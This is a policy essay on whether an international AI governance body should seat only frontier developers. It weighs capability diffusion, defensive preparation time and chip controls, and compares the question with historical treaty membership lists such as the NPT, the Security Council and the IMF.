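Any particular capability spreads, but being at the frontier does not. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of policy. A policy with a "frontier target" addresses the most advanced systems at any given time, whatever they can do. A policy with a "fixed-capability target" addresses one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Toner compares pursuing a fixed-capability target to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

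Suppose two developers can afford to build a model with a dangerous skill today, and that number grows fivefold each time the cost falls tenfold. If the cost falls sixfold a year, ten developers can build the model after 1.3 years and fifty after 2.6. Suppose also that each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing its weights in any given year, independently of the others.

| When | Developers able to build it | Chance that someone publishes within a year | The same, if the two founders never publish |
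|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 19% | 0% |
| After 1.3 years | 10 | 65% | 57% |
| After 2.6 years | 50 | 99.5% | 99.4% |

These numbers are invented, and real developers influence each other, but the pattern holds for any similar numbers. An agreement between the founders removes all of the risk at first and almost none less than three years later, even if both comply. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that controlling which systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

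Some dangers, such as losing control of a system more capable than any before it, come only from the newest systems. For these dangers, the top row of the calculation applies as long as the same two developers lead. The argument that a small group can no longer prevent the harm once the capability spreads therefore holds for dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, but not for those that arise only at the frontier.

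Some dangers come from models that were never at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They worry that specialised biological models like it could help someone design a weapon. A group made up of the companies with the largest training runs might have no special knowledge of such a model and no control over it.

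The danger from a fixed level of capability can also shrink. A model that finds a certain class of software flaw is much less useful to an attacker after defenders have used a better model to fix those flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this in its definition of an unacceptable risk, so the same model can fall above or below the line depending on how resilient society is when its weights are released. Biological dangers are harder to reduce this way. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that designing and releasing a bioweapon may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population, even for a government with far more computing power than the attacker.

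### The interval for preparing defences

Supporters of a small group can answer that its members usually meet a danger first and can use the time before it spreads to prepare. Anthropic did something like this in 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions. A column in UN Today objects that a private company made this choice with no government mandate or international oversight. That objection supports involving a body of governments, which would need to include the leading developers' governments.

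Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and suggests ways to use it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, pay for vaccines that work against many viruses, and help the operators of power grids and hospitals rework their security. Most of these measures would not require a better AI model than the attacker's, but they take time, and AISI's figures suggest an interval of only four to seven months for cyber skills.

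Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models whether such a head start is long enough. Selected defenders must finish putting protection in place before adversaries get an equivalent model by their own means, such as theft or distillation, and before a general release. Let defenders finish at an average rate μ and adversaries succeed at an average rate λ, both per year, with a general release after τ years. The chance that the defenders are in time is

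P = [μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so a sophisticated adversary takes just over a year on average. Suppose a hospital network needs six months on average to protect itself (μ = 2), and a follower publishes an equivalent model at the end of AISI's interval. The network has a 42 per cent chance of being in time if the interval is four months and a 56 per cent chance if it is seven. If the network needs a year on average, the chances fall to 25 and 35 per cent. Commey assumes the baseline rather than measuring it, but slow defenders would do badly under most plausible values.

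The useful part of the interval may be even shorter, because it begins only when somebody notices the danger. Pilz and colleagues expect that developers will sometimes overlook a dangerous ability until the model is widely available. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking, leaving no interval at all. But leaders often have a model for months before they release it, and they could give defenders access during that time.

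The argument from early warning supports a small group only if its members share what they learn with countries outside it. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) notes that many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological and cyber risks, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended. A group that protected only its own networks during the interval would leave those countries unprepared.

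### Control over releases and chips

Leading developers can also decide what to release. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says the model scored 81.0 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5. Nobody has independently verified these results. The published model still did better than the previous Kimi. In October, China also proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware.

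Restraint of this kind helps, but it is easy to undo. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so each time a closed model advances that frontier, Moonshot can publish a stronger model without breaking its promise. A developer outside the group would not have made even this promise, and one release from it would make the capability permanently available to everyone.

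Commey argues that withholding a model holds back only those who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. An amateur hacker may have no alternative, so withholding can stop him while it lasts. But a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may get a substitute sooner than a small hospital does, in which case withholding delays the defender more than the attacker. The group therefore cannot assume that keeping a model closed always favours defence. This does not prove that release is better, since release would also help every amateur.

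Controlling chips is the leaders' best way to address dangers from frontier models, but it works poorly against dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the world-class clusters that train frontier models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Large chip clusters are a roughly similar bottleneck, but a model file that has already been downloaded is not.

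The leaders do not hold this power as a group, however. The United States uses chip controls against China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes them as a source of fresh friction when the two presidents met in November. If these two members agreed to ration chips to everyone else, they could slow new competitors considerably, but nothing in the reported terms of their dialogue suggests that they plan to.

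### Leaders making rules about diffusion

However, the two governments have discussed keeping advanced models away from third parties. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at the Beijing summit in May 2026, their delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said the aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The terms reported in September mentioned no such protocol.

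Two members, the United States and China, could do a lot towards this aim at present, because most of the leading closed models are American and most of the largest open-weight models are Chinese. Their governments could require better protection against theft and set conditions for publishing weights. But controls on new models would not stop a group that could harm others with an older one. In July, two months after Bessent's remarks, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. When the British and American institutes tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder.

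China would also have to give up something it values. According to The Daily Jagran, Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries. A protocol that covered only closed models would require little of China, but capability could still spread through open weights, the main route. Covering open weights would have a real effect until a developer in a third country could build an equivalent, so if the two governments want such a rule, they have reason to agree on it soon. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues more generally that slowing the spread gives time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination gets harder.

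### Would a larger group do better?

If a small group can no longer prevent the harm, a larger one may not be able to either. Adding forty members to the body would not let it recall a model whose weights are already public. Anyone who argues for replacing the small group with a larger one needs to show that the extra members would help.

Countries with weak AI industries would still have a part in containing fixed-level dangers. A person with a dangerous model needs other things to do harm, and governments can control some of them. Pilz and colleagues mention laboratory equipment and the screening of DNA orders. Every state has authority over the laboratories, hospitals and power stations on its own territory. A supplier of synthetic DNA in a country that has never trained a large model could matter more to preventing an attack than another company with a large model. Ryan similarly argues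 that inspection has to reach the places where the risks are. He is criticising a proposed coalition of democracies, but the criticism applies at least as well to a group of AI builders. He also acknowledges that such inspection is hard. Negotiators spent a decade on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons before the talks collapsed in 2001.

These are good reasons for a broad body, but they have little to do with AI capability. Admitting each new holder as capability spreads would make the body larger without necessarily bringing in the states with the DNA suppliers or the weakest hospitals.

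### If the agreement caps the frontier

Frontier dangers are the best case for a small group, because the leaders keep their special position as long as the frontier keeps moving. An agreement to halt the frontier could end that position by setting a performance ceiling, which would let followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues considered only technical and practical ceilings, so applying their model to a ceiling set by treaty is an inference.

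Suppose the founders agree not to train anything more capable than their current best models. If costs fall sixfold a year, even a follower with a hundredth of their budget reaches the cap after 2.6 years. The founders can then no longer claim seats on the grounds that they build the most capable systems. That claim weakens the better the agreement works and the longer it lasts. The newcomers also become more important to the agreement, because any of them could exceed the cap.

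The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the cap does not stop the followers. If the founders combined it with tight controls on chips, followers might never get near it. Costs also have to keep falling, which may happen more slowly if leaders train nothing bigger and so discover fewer of the methods that followers later use. Followers that depend on distillation could still learn from models up to the level of the cap, but would have none above it to learn from. Pilz and colleagues' basic model also assumes that every developer has a constant budget, has equal access to better methods and can use only the models it trains itself.

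The form of the cap also matters, because a limit on training compute protects the founders' position for much longer than a limit on performance does. Under a compute limit, the founders could keep improving their methods, so their models would still get better. A follower would draw level only when it could afford the permitted amount of compute and had equally good methods. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a follower with a tenth of the necessary budget would need about 6.6 years to afford that much compute through falling chip prices alone.

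Even after followers reached the ceiling, the founders would still have the most chips. They could therefore run more copies of a model for defence, and they could break the agreement fastest and by the widest margin. An agreement would still need them, but it would need others as well. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few actors have the capability, and that a long one may require global coordination and strict oversight of compute. A six-month cap could probably work without new members, but a cap of several years would need a way to admit the followers or restrain them from outside.

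All of this is hypothetical. Neither government has proposed a cap, and at the November summit Trump rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

### When diffusion defeats the case

The spread of capability defeats the case for limiting membership to a small group of builders when the danger comes from a fixed skill, people can already get that skill from someone outside the group or from a public file, and defences take longer to prepare than the skill takes to spread. A biological design tool that needs little compute would meet all three conditions. The governments of countries with leading AI companies would still be useful members of a body dealing with such a tool, but they would have no stronger claim to membership than many others.

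The spread of a capability weakens the case without defeating it when the leaders still control most of the routes by which it spreads and can make good use of the time before others acquire it. Cyberattack skills probably met these conditions at the end of 2026. The newest skills were still confined to closed models, and two governments had authority over most of the developers likely to reproduce them. But open-weight developers were months behind, so a two-member agreement would have had to either restrain their releases or quickly help a great many outsiders defend themselves.

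The case for capability-based membership holds when only the newest systems are dangerous, few developers can assemble the chips to train them, and no long-lasting cap lets the others catch up. Even then, the seats must go to whoever leads at the time. A body that deals with both frontier dangers and dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability would have trouble using one membership list. The two or three governments it needs to limit training are far too few to organise defences against models that everyone already has.

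## What happened where membership lists were fixed?

Giving seats to whoever leads at the time requires a list that can change. Governments have written several lists that cannot change, or hardly can, and have lived with the results for thirty to eighty years. Two concern nuclear weapons, one concerns the United Nations Security Council, and one concerns climate change.

### The nuclear date of 1967

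The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sorts its members into two classes. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested in 1964. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons on. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their peaceful nuclear work, which the treaty does not require of the five. All members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline.

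India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Israel also stayed out, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons, although it has never acknowledged a test. These four countries bring the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. The treaty recognizes only five of them as nuclear-weapon states, so India could join only by giving up its weapons.

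Moving the date would require amending the treaty, which the parties have never done. A third of the parties, or 64 out of 190, can demand a conference to discuss an amendment. Approval needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every other party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. All of those states must then ratify the change. The board has 35 members, so the five nuclear-weapon states share their veto with up to thirty other governments. An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

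The states without nuclear weapons had one good chance to bargain. The treaty required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1990, a group of non-aligned states led by Mexico refused to endorse the final declaration of a review conference unless the nuclear powers committed to a timetable for negotiating a complete test ban. The United States and Britain refused, and the conference ended without a declaration. But the decision on extension was only five years away, pressure for a test ban grew, and negotiations opened in January 1994. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the NPT indefinitely. They could not have changed the 1967 date at that conference, since they were deciding only how long the treaty would last. But until then the states without nuclear weapons could withhold their support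 for an indefinite extension, and they have had no comparable leverage since.

The parties still hold regular review conferences, which work by consensus. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The American delegation insisted on a sentence ruling out nuclear weapons for Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". He then sought a purely procedural agreement on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The treaty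 remains in force, though experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) think it has lost legitimacy. In late November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The fixed list is at most an indirect cause of these failures. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed meeting on the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over a Ukrainian power plant that Russia had occupied. Neither dispute was about the 1967 cutoff. However, Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the Iran dispute only partly explains the latest failure, because the draft had other shortcomings. *A Broken Bargain*, by the British security think tank BASIC, identifies a deeper strain in the treaty's central trade, in which most states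 forgo nuclear weapons while those that have them pursue disarmament. That strain does involve the list, because the five listed states have kept both their weapons and their status.

Governments have also changed how they treat a country that tested after the cutoff while keeping the definition of a nuclear-weapon state. In 2008 India offered to accept IAEA safeguards on its civilian reactors, and in return the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from a rule that had kept it out of most nuclear trade. India gained much of the practical recognition it wanted, but in law it is still not a nuclear-weapon state.

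### Five permanent seats

Article 23 of the United Nations Charter of 1945 names China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States as permanent members of the Security Council, the body that can impose sanctions and authorise force. These were the main powers on the winning side of the Second World War. The Charter sets no test for permanent membership, so a country need not stay powerful to keep its seat. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the UN's members and ratification by two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members. Each permanent member can therefore block its own removal, the addition of a rival to the list and any change to its veto.

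Governments have enlarged the UN Security Council once. By 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, mainly because colonies had become independent, and the new states wanted more places on the Council. In December the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, and it took effect in August 1965. Both sides in the Cold War were courting the new states, which probably made it hard for the permanent members to refuse.

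The concession gave elected members more influence. A decision had needed seven votes out of eleven and now needed nine out of fifteen, so when the five permanent members agreed, they had to win over four elected members instead of two. But no other state gained permanent membership or a veto, and no permanent member lost either. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned for permanent seats in 2005, but their proposal never came to a vote.

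Two permanent seats on the UN Security Council have changed hands without an amendment. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Article 23 of the Charter still contains the old names. Both changes concerned who represented a state already on the list, so neither is much of a precedent for replacing France with India.

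### Forty-four vetoes over the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, whose text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), contains the closest thing to a list of capability holders. Any state may join, but under Article XIV the treaty enters into force only after all 44 listed states have ratified it. To be listed, a state had to belong to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. It also had to have taken part in the forum's 1996 session and appeared in IAEA tables, from December 1995 and April 1996, of countries with power or research reactors. The list includes the United States and Russia, but also Bangladesh, Colombia and Zaire, as it was then called.

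By March 2026, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but these included only 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the speaker of its lower house justified the withdrawal by noting that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years. At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified and nine of the 44 were also missing, so the 30 ratifications added since then have not brought the treaty closer to taking effect.

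*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by an analyst who followed the talks in Geneva, shows that the long list grew out of a much shorter one. Britain, Russia and China wanted to be sure of binding eight states: the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. In March 1996 the British delegation floated a formula covering only those eight. India and Israel objected to being singled out, Egypt and other Arab states feared that the formula would legitimise Israel's nuclear status, and some of the five disliked sharing a category with newcomers. A broad technical criterion avoided naming the real targets, but it also gave a veto to dozens of states that nobody was worried about.

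States proposed several ways to avoid the vetoes, but none was adopted. Iran proposed that ratification by 65 of 68 states with nuclear technology would be enough. The United States suggested either a 95 per cent threshold or a conference after two years, at which ratifying states could waive the requirement if the five nuclear-weapon states had ratified. Mexico called that condition "multi-hostage taking". Austria wanted to let ratifying states apply the treaty provisionally, but the United States doubted that provisional rules could support inspecting a state that refused to cooperate.

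Under heavy pressure from Russia and Britain, the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, instead put a strict list in his draft of 28 May. The list consisted of the 37 states due to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, warned that countries insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". India then blocked the text in Geneva. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, India objected to the entry-into-force rule and to the lack of a dated commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September.

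Johnson contrasts this with treaties that took effect early and then grew. The NPT needed ratification by only three named states and any forty others. China and France did not join until 1992, so a rule requiring every nuclear-capable state would probably have kept the treaty from taking effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 states. The Clinton administration used the approaching start date to persuade the American Senate to ratify, because latecomers would miss important posts and early decisions. Under the test-ban rule, a listed state that stays out misses nothing, since the organisation cannot fully start without it.

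The list is now hard to shorten, because the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force, when Annex 2 no longer matters. Until then, the ratifying states can hold conferences to decide, by consensus, how to encourage the others to ratify. The same negotiators wrote a more flexible rule for the treaty's executive council. At least a third of each region's seats would go to states chosen for relevant nuclear capabilities, using criteria such as monitoring expertise, and members would serve about two years. That rule has never been used, because the treaty is not in force.

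### The climate annexes

The UN climate convention of 1992 contains lists that most states would rather stay off. Annex I names the industrialised countries (the OECD members at the time and the former communist economies of Europe), which accepted stronger duties to limit emissions. Annex II names only the OECD members, which must also help pay for action in poorer countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding emission targets only for Annex I states.

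The annexes hardly changed as the world economy shifted. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006 but is still outside Annex I. So are South Korea, which joined the OECD in 1996, and rich oil exporters such as Qatar. All the additions have been European. Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco were added in the late 1990s, when the Czech Republic and Slovakia also replaced Czechoslovakia. Malta followed in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013. Turkey refused to join the convention while it was listed in both annexes, and became a party in 2004 after the other parties had removed it from Annex II.

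The convention's parties try to agree on changes to an annex by consensus, and if they fail, a three-quarters majority can decide. But the provision for reviewing the lists requires "the approval of the Party concerned", so a state that benefits from being off the list can refuse to go on it. The provision also set only one deadline, at the end of 1998. Russia proposed regular reviews in 2011, but the parties never adopted the proposal.

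Richer countries argue that states should take on heavier duties as their incomes and emissions rise. Developing countries reply that the early industrialisers caused most of the warming to date and have not kept their own promises, so adding others to the list would mainly reduce the pressure on those already there. Both arguments have merit, and the dispute has done damage. The American government rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 partly because China and India had no targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided using the annexes by having every country set its own target. The dispute then shifted to finance, and in 2024 the parties agreed that developed countries would take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 and that others could contribute voluntarily.

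### Why members refuse, and when they give way

Members that gain from a rule lose something by sharing it, so they need a reason to agree. Suppose a body is worth V in total to its n members, who share that value equally. Admitting one more state leaves each of them with V/(n + 1). If they refuse, there is a chance p that the excluded state retaliates and destroys a fraction d of the body's value, so each member can expect V(1 − pd)/n. Admission is the better choice for them if

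V/(n + 1) > V(1 − pd)/n, which simplifies to pd > 1/(n + 1)

For a newcomer to be admitted, the expected damage has to exceed a sixth of the body's value in a body of five, and a third in a body of two. The threshold is lower if the newcomer brings something useful, and it differs between members if their shares are unequal. Where every member has a veto, the most reluctant one decides. Other things equal, the smallest bodies are the hardest to enter, so a third seat in the US–China dialogue would be especially hard to get.

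The political scientist Bernhard Zangl and his co-authors reach a compatible conclusion. They argue that a rising state can get an institution to adapt if it can undermine the institution (d) and credibly threaten to do so (p). India and Brazil won places in the core negotiating group of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had consisted of the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada. WTO agreements need consensus, so the two could hold up a trade round. China persuaded the established powers to make the International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitor financial stability more even-handedly. The IMF had previously focused mainly on developing countries and exchange rates. Both institutions adapted, but with difficulty and only in part.

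Those successes did not require anyone to rewrite a list in a treaty. The WTO's core group was informal, and the IMF case was about how the fund examines economies, not the regular reviews in which it adjusts votes. These cases are good evidence that incumbents yield to pressure, but weaker evidence that they would give up a seat protected by a veto.

Phillip Lipscy, another political scientist, argues that when a dissatisfied state has good alternatives to an institution, its threat to leave is credible and incumbents have to adjust. He compared the IMF with the World Bank, which have similar rules and almost the same members. Governments that dislike the World Bank can lend through regional banks or their own aid agencies, but for much of the IMF's history, a country in a currency crisis had few alternatives. Lipscy found that voting power followed changes in economic weight more closely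 in the World Bank than in the IMF. His argument also fits the Security Council, because no other body can give the use of force the same legal authority.

An AI body would face stronger pressure than the Security Council has. Excluded states may soon have an alternative in WAICO, the organisation China proposed. A state whose developers are a few months behind can also undermine an agreement among the leaders by letting those developers publish their model weights, so diffusion gives outsiders bargaining power. But the threat is credible only if the government controls its developers. If a company will publish for commercial reasons regardless of what its government wants, the government can't offer to prevent publication in return for a seat.

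### Entrenchment through procedure and through substance

A treaty can entrench its early members procedurally, by letting them block changes to the membership list, or substantively, by making it slower or impossible for outsiders to acquire what would qualify them. It can also do both.

| List | Who can block a change | What holds others back |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | The five, and treaty members on the IAEA board | All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons |
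| Security Council | The five | Nothing in the membership rules |
| Test-ban treaty | No amendment is possible before entry into force | A ban on testing new designs |
| Climate annexes | The state that others want to move | Nothing; the listed states have the heavier duties |

India objected to the substance of the test ban. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and India only one. In Johnson's account, India argued that stopping everyone then would freeze weapons development at different levels and preserve the advantage of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, unless they also agreed to disarm by a fixed date. India was right about the effect of a ban, though it was also keeping open its own option to test, which it used two years later.

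Regular review can correct procedural entrenchment but does little about substantive entrenchment. If the NPT's parties replaced the 1967 cutoff date with an assessment every five years, a non-nuclear member could pass only by breaking its promise not to build a bomb. An AI body could likewise keep the same member states, however often it tested candidates, if those members had the power to license large training runs and refused licences to outsiders.

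Limiting the spread of a dangerous capability may be the whole purpose of an agreement, so not every such restriction is a defect. Some blocking rules are not defects either. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that the founders of the main post-war organisations used legal safeguards to balance the interests of powerful and weaker states. The climate convention's consent rule, for example, protects Bangladesh as well as China. An AI body that removed all vetoes to keep its list current might lose the trust of smaller states.

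### The case for a fixed date

The NPT gives nuclear status only to states that had exploded a bomb by a cutoff date eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could rush to qualify. Without a cutoff, any state that tested a bomb later would also have gained that status. India, Pakistan and North Korea still tested bombs, but this did not give them a recognised right to their weapons.

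The certainty of a fixed list also made it easier for other governments to sign. A state giving up nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours are giving them up too, and BASIC describes this shared interest in restraint as part of the treaty's foundation. If the definition had admitted newcomers, every signatory would have had to wonder which neighbour might join the list next. There are now nine nuclear-armed states, and *Risky Business*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40.

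No one can establish how much of that success was due to the date, because American security guarantees, the expense of a weapons programme and export controls also discouraged states from building bombs. But the date did no obvious harm to participation, since almost every state joined. The test-ban treaty used a fixed list much worse. Its negotiators required every listed state to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, whereas the NPT's negotiators froze a definition and let their treaty take effect without most of the states it might concern.

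The argument about rewards applies only partly to AI. A seat might encourage a government to fund a larger training run, and a fixed date would remove that incentive. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to reach the frontier, and few would slow down because a committee had closed its membership.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

A nuclear test is a single event with a date, and other countries can detect it. Governments seldom dispute whether a test took place, though they can argue about what it means. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. In 2006, when the network was about 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations around the world detected a small North Korean test. The network now has 307 certified facilities.

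No event comparable to a nuclear test marks the arrival of an AI capability, as the conflicting estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. If a treaty had limited membership to those who reached a certain level by a certain day, the parties would have had to settle such disputes before they knew who was in. Nuclear negotiators accepted a somewhat inaccurate definition because it was clear, even though a state like Israel could have the weapons without meeting it.

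The 1967 date also still works in one respect, because a state that could explode a nuclear weapon in 1966 and kept its arsenal is still a nuclear power with dangerous weapons. By contrast, a developer that led in AI in 2026 and then stopped developing it would soon lose any special ability to prevent harm.

Nuclear capability spread slowly as well. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown by only four in the almost sixty years since 1967, even if Israel is left out of the 1967 count, partly because enriched uranium, unlike software, cannot be downloaded. AI followers usually match the leaders' earlier results within months. The NPT entered into force twenty months after it opened for signature, which was fast for a treaty of its importance. Even at that pace, a treaty's list of AI leaders could need correcting before the treaty took effect.

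## How have other bodies revised their lists?

An outdated list is manageable if the treaty includes a way to correct it. Four international bodies have rules for doing so. Countries that joined the Antarctic Treaty after its founders can vote only while they do research in Antarctica. The IMF reviews its members' voting shares at least every five years. Financial regulators publish a new list of the world's most important banks every November. The member states of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, elect its Council every two years.

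### Votes for research in Antarctica

Twelve countries that had been active in Antarctica during a research programme of 1957–58 signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. The countries with a vote decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Under Article IX of *The Antarctic Treaty*, a country that joins later has a vote only "during such times as" it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial research activity there". The treaty's examples are setting up a scientific station and sending an expedition. The twelve founders face no such test, so any of them could close all its stations and keep its vote.

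Another 46 countries have joined the Antarctic Treaty since 1959, according to the Secretariat's *Parties*. An earlier edition counts 17 of them as having gained a vote, which makes 29 voters in all. The existing voters decide whether an applicant has done enough research to vote. They admitted Poland first, in 1977, and most of the others in the 1980s, including India and Brazil in 1983. Malaysia was then urging the United Nations to take a larger role in Antarctica, which probably made the founders more willing to admit big developing countries.

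East Germany is the only country to have lost its vote under the Antarctic Treaty, and that was because it ceased to exist in 1990. No country appears to have lost its vote for doing too little research. One reason is that voters are supposed to do "substantial" research, but nobody has defined "substantial". *Demonstration of "substantial research activity" to acquire consultative status* (2016) points out that the treaty's members have no agreed way to check whether a country meets the test. Applicants have usually built a station, which mainly shows that they can get people and equipment to Antarctica, not that they do much science. Voters also face no scheduled review of whether they still qualify, and because meetings decide by consensus, it would be hard to remove a member that objected. The need for consensus can also keep newcomers out, as in 2024, when the voters failed to agree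 on applications from Canada and Belarus.

### Voting shares at the IMF

Almost every country belongs to the IMF, so governments argue about how many votes each member has rather than who may join. The IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* (2023) explains that a member's quota largely determines its votes, the money it must provide and the amount it can borrow. Governments generally want a larger quota, even though it requires them to provide more money.

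The IMF has a formula that suggests what each member's share should be. Leaving out a small adjustment in favour of smaller economies, it is

share = 0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves

Each term is the country's share of the world total. Openness reflects its trade and other international payments, and variability reflects how much its foreign income and capital flows vary. The IMF has updated the data for this formula every year since 2019, but negotiators use the result only as a guide.

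The IMF's rules call for a review of quotas at least every five years, and any change needs 85 per cent of the votes. T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF* puts the American share of quotas at 17 per cent, so the United States can block a change even if all other members support it. It has protected this veto as its share has declined. In 1978, when that share was close to 20 per cent, governments raised the majority needed to amend the IMF's founding articles from 80 to 85 per cent.

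In 2010, the IMF's members agreed to double total quotas and shift some of the voting power. The Congressional Research Service (2015) calculated that 6 per cent of all quotas would move to emerging and developing countries, with China, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey gaining the most. The package also included an amendment to the IMF's articles, which needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes. Most governments accepted it quickly, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94 per cent of the votes had accepted it (IMF, *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*), and the new quotas took effect that month. China became the third-largest member, with 6.394 per cent of total quotas (Yicai Global, *Will the International Monetary Fund Introduce Reform in the 16th General Review*).

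The 2010 package also made every seat on the IMF's executive board elected. Until then, the five countries with the biggest quotas had each appointed a director. In practice this changed little for those five, since a country with enough votes can still elect a director by itself.

Later reviews have left the shares almost as they were. The fifteenth ended in 2020 without an increase. The sixteenth ended in December 2023 with an agreement to raise every quota by half, which leaves each member's share unchanged. The increase had still not taken effect in September 2026, when BRICS finance ministers urged the IMF to implement it without further delay, according to Rediff's *BRICS finance chiefs push for greater emerging market representation in IMF, World* (2026). Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the next review, due in 2028,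 as the first opportunity since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. They see American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role as one of the main obstacles.

### The annual list of important banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. The G20 countries set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis. Each November it names the banks whose failure could do the most damage to the world economy. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), these banks must hold extra capital and other funding that can absorb losses, plan for their own failure, and meet stricter demands from their supervisors. They do not get a seat on the FSB or a vote in its decisions.

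The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, designed the score behind the list. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* uses thirteen indicators in five groups. For most indicators the calculation compares the bank with a sample that includes the 75 largest banks in the world:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample)

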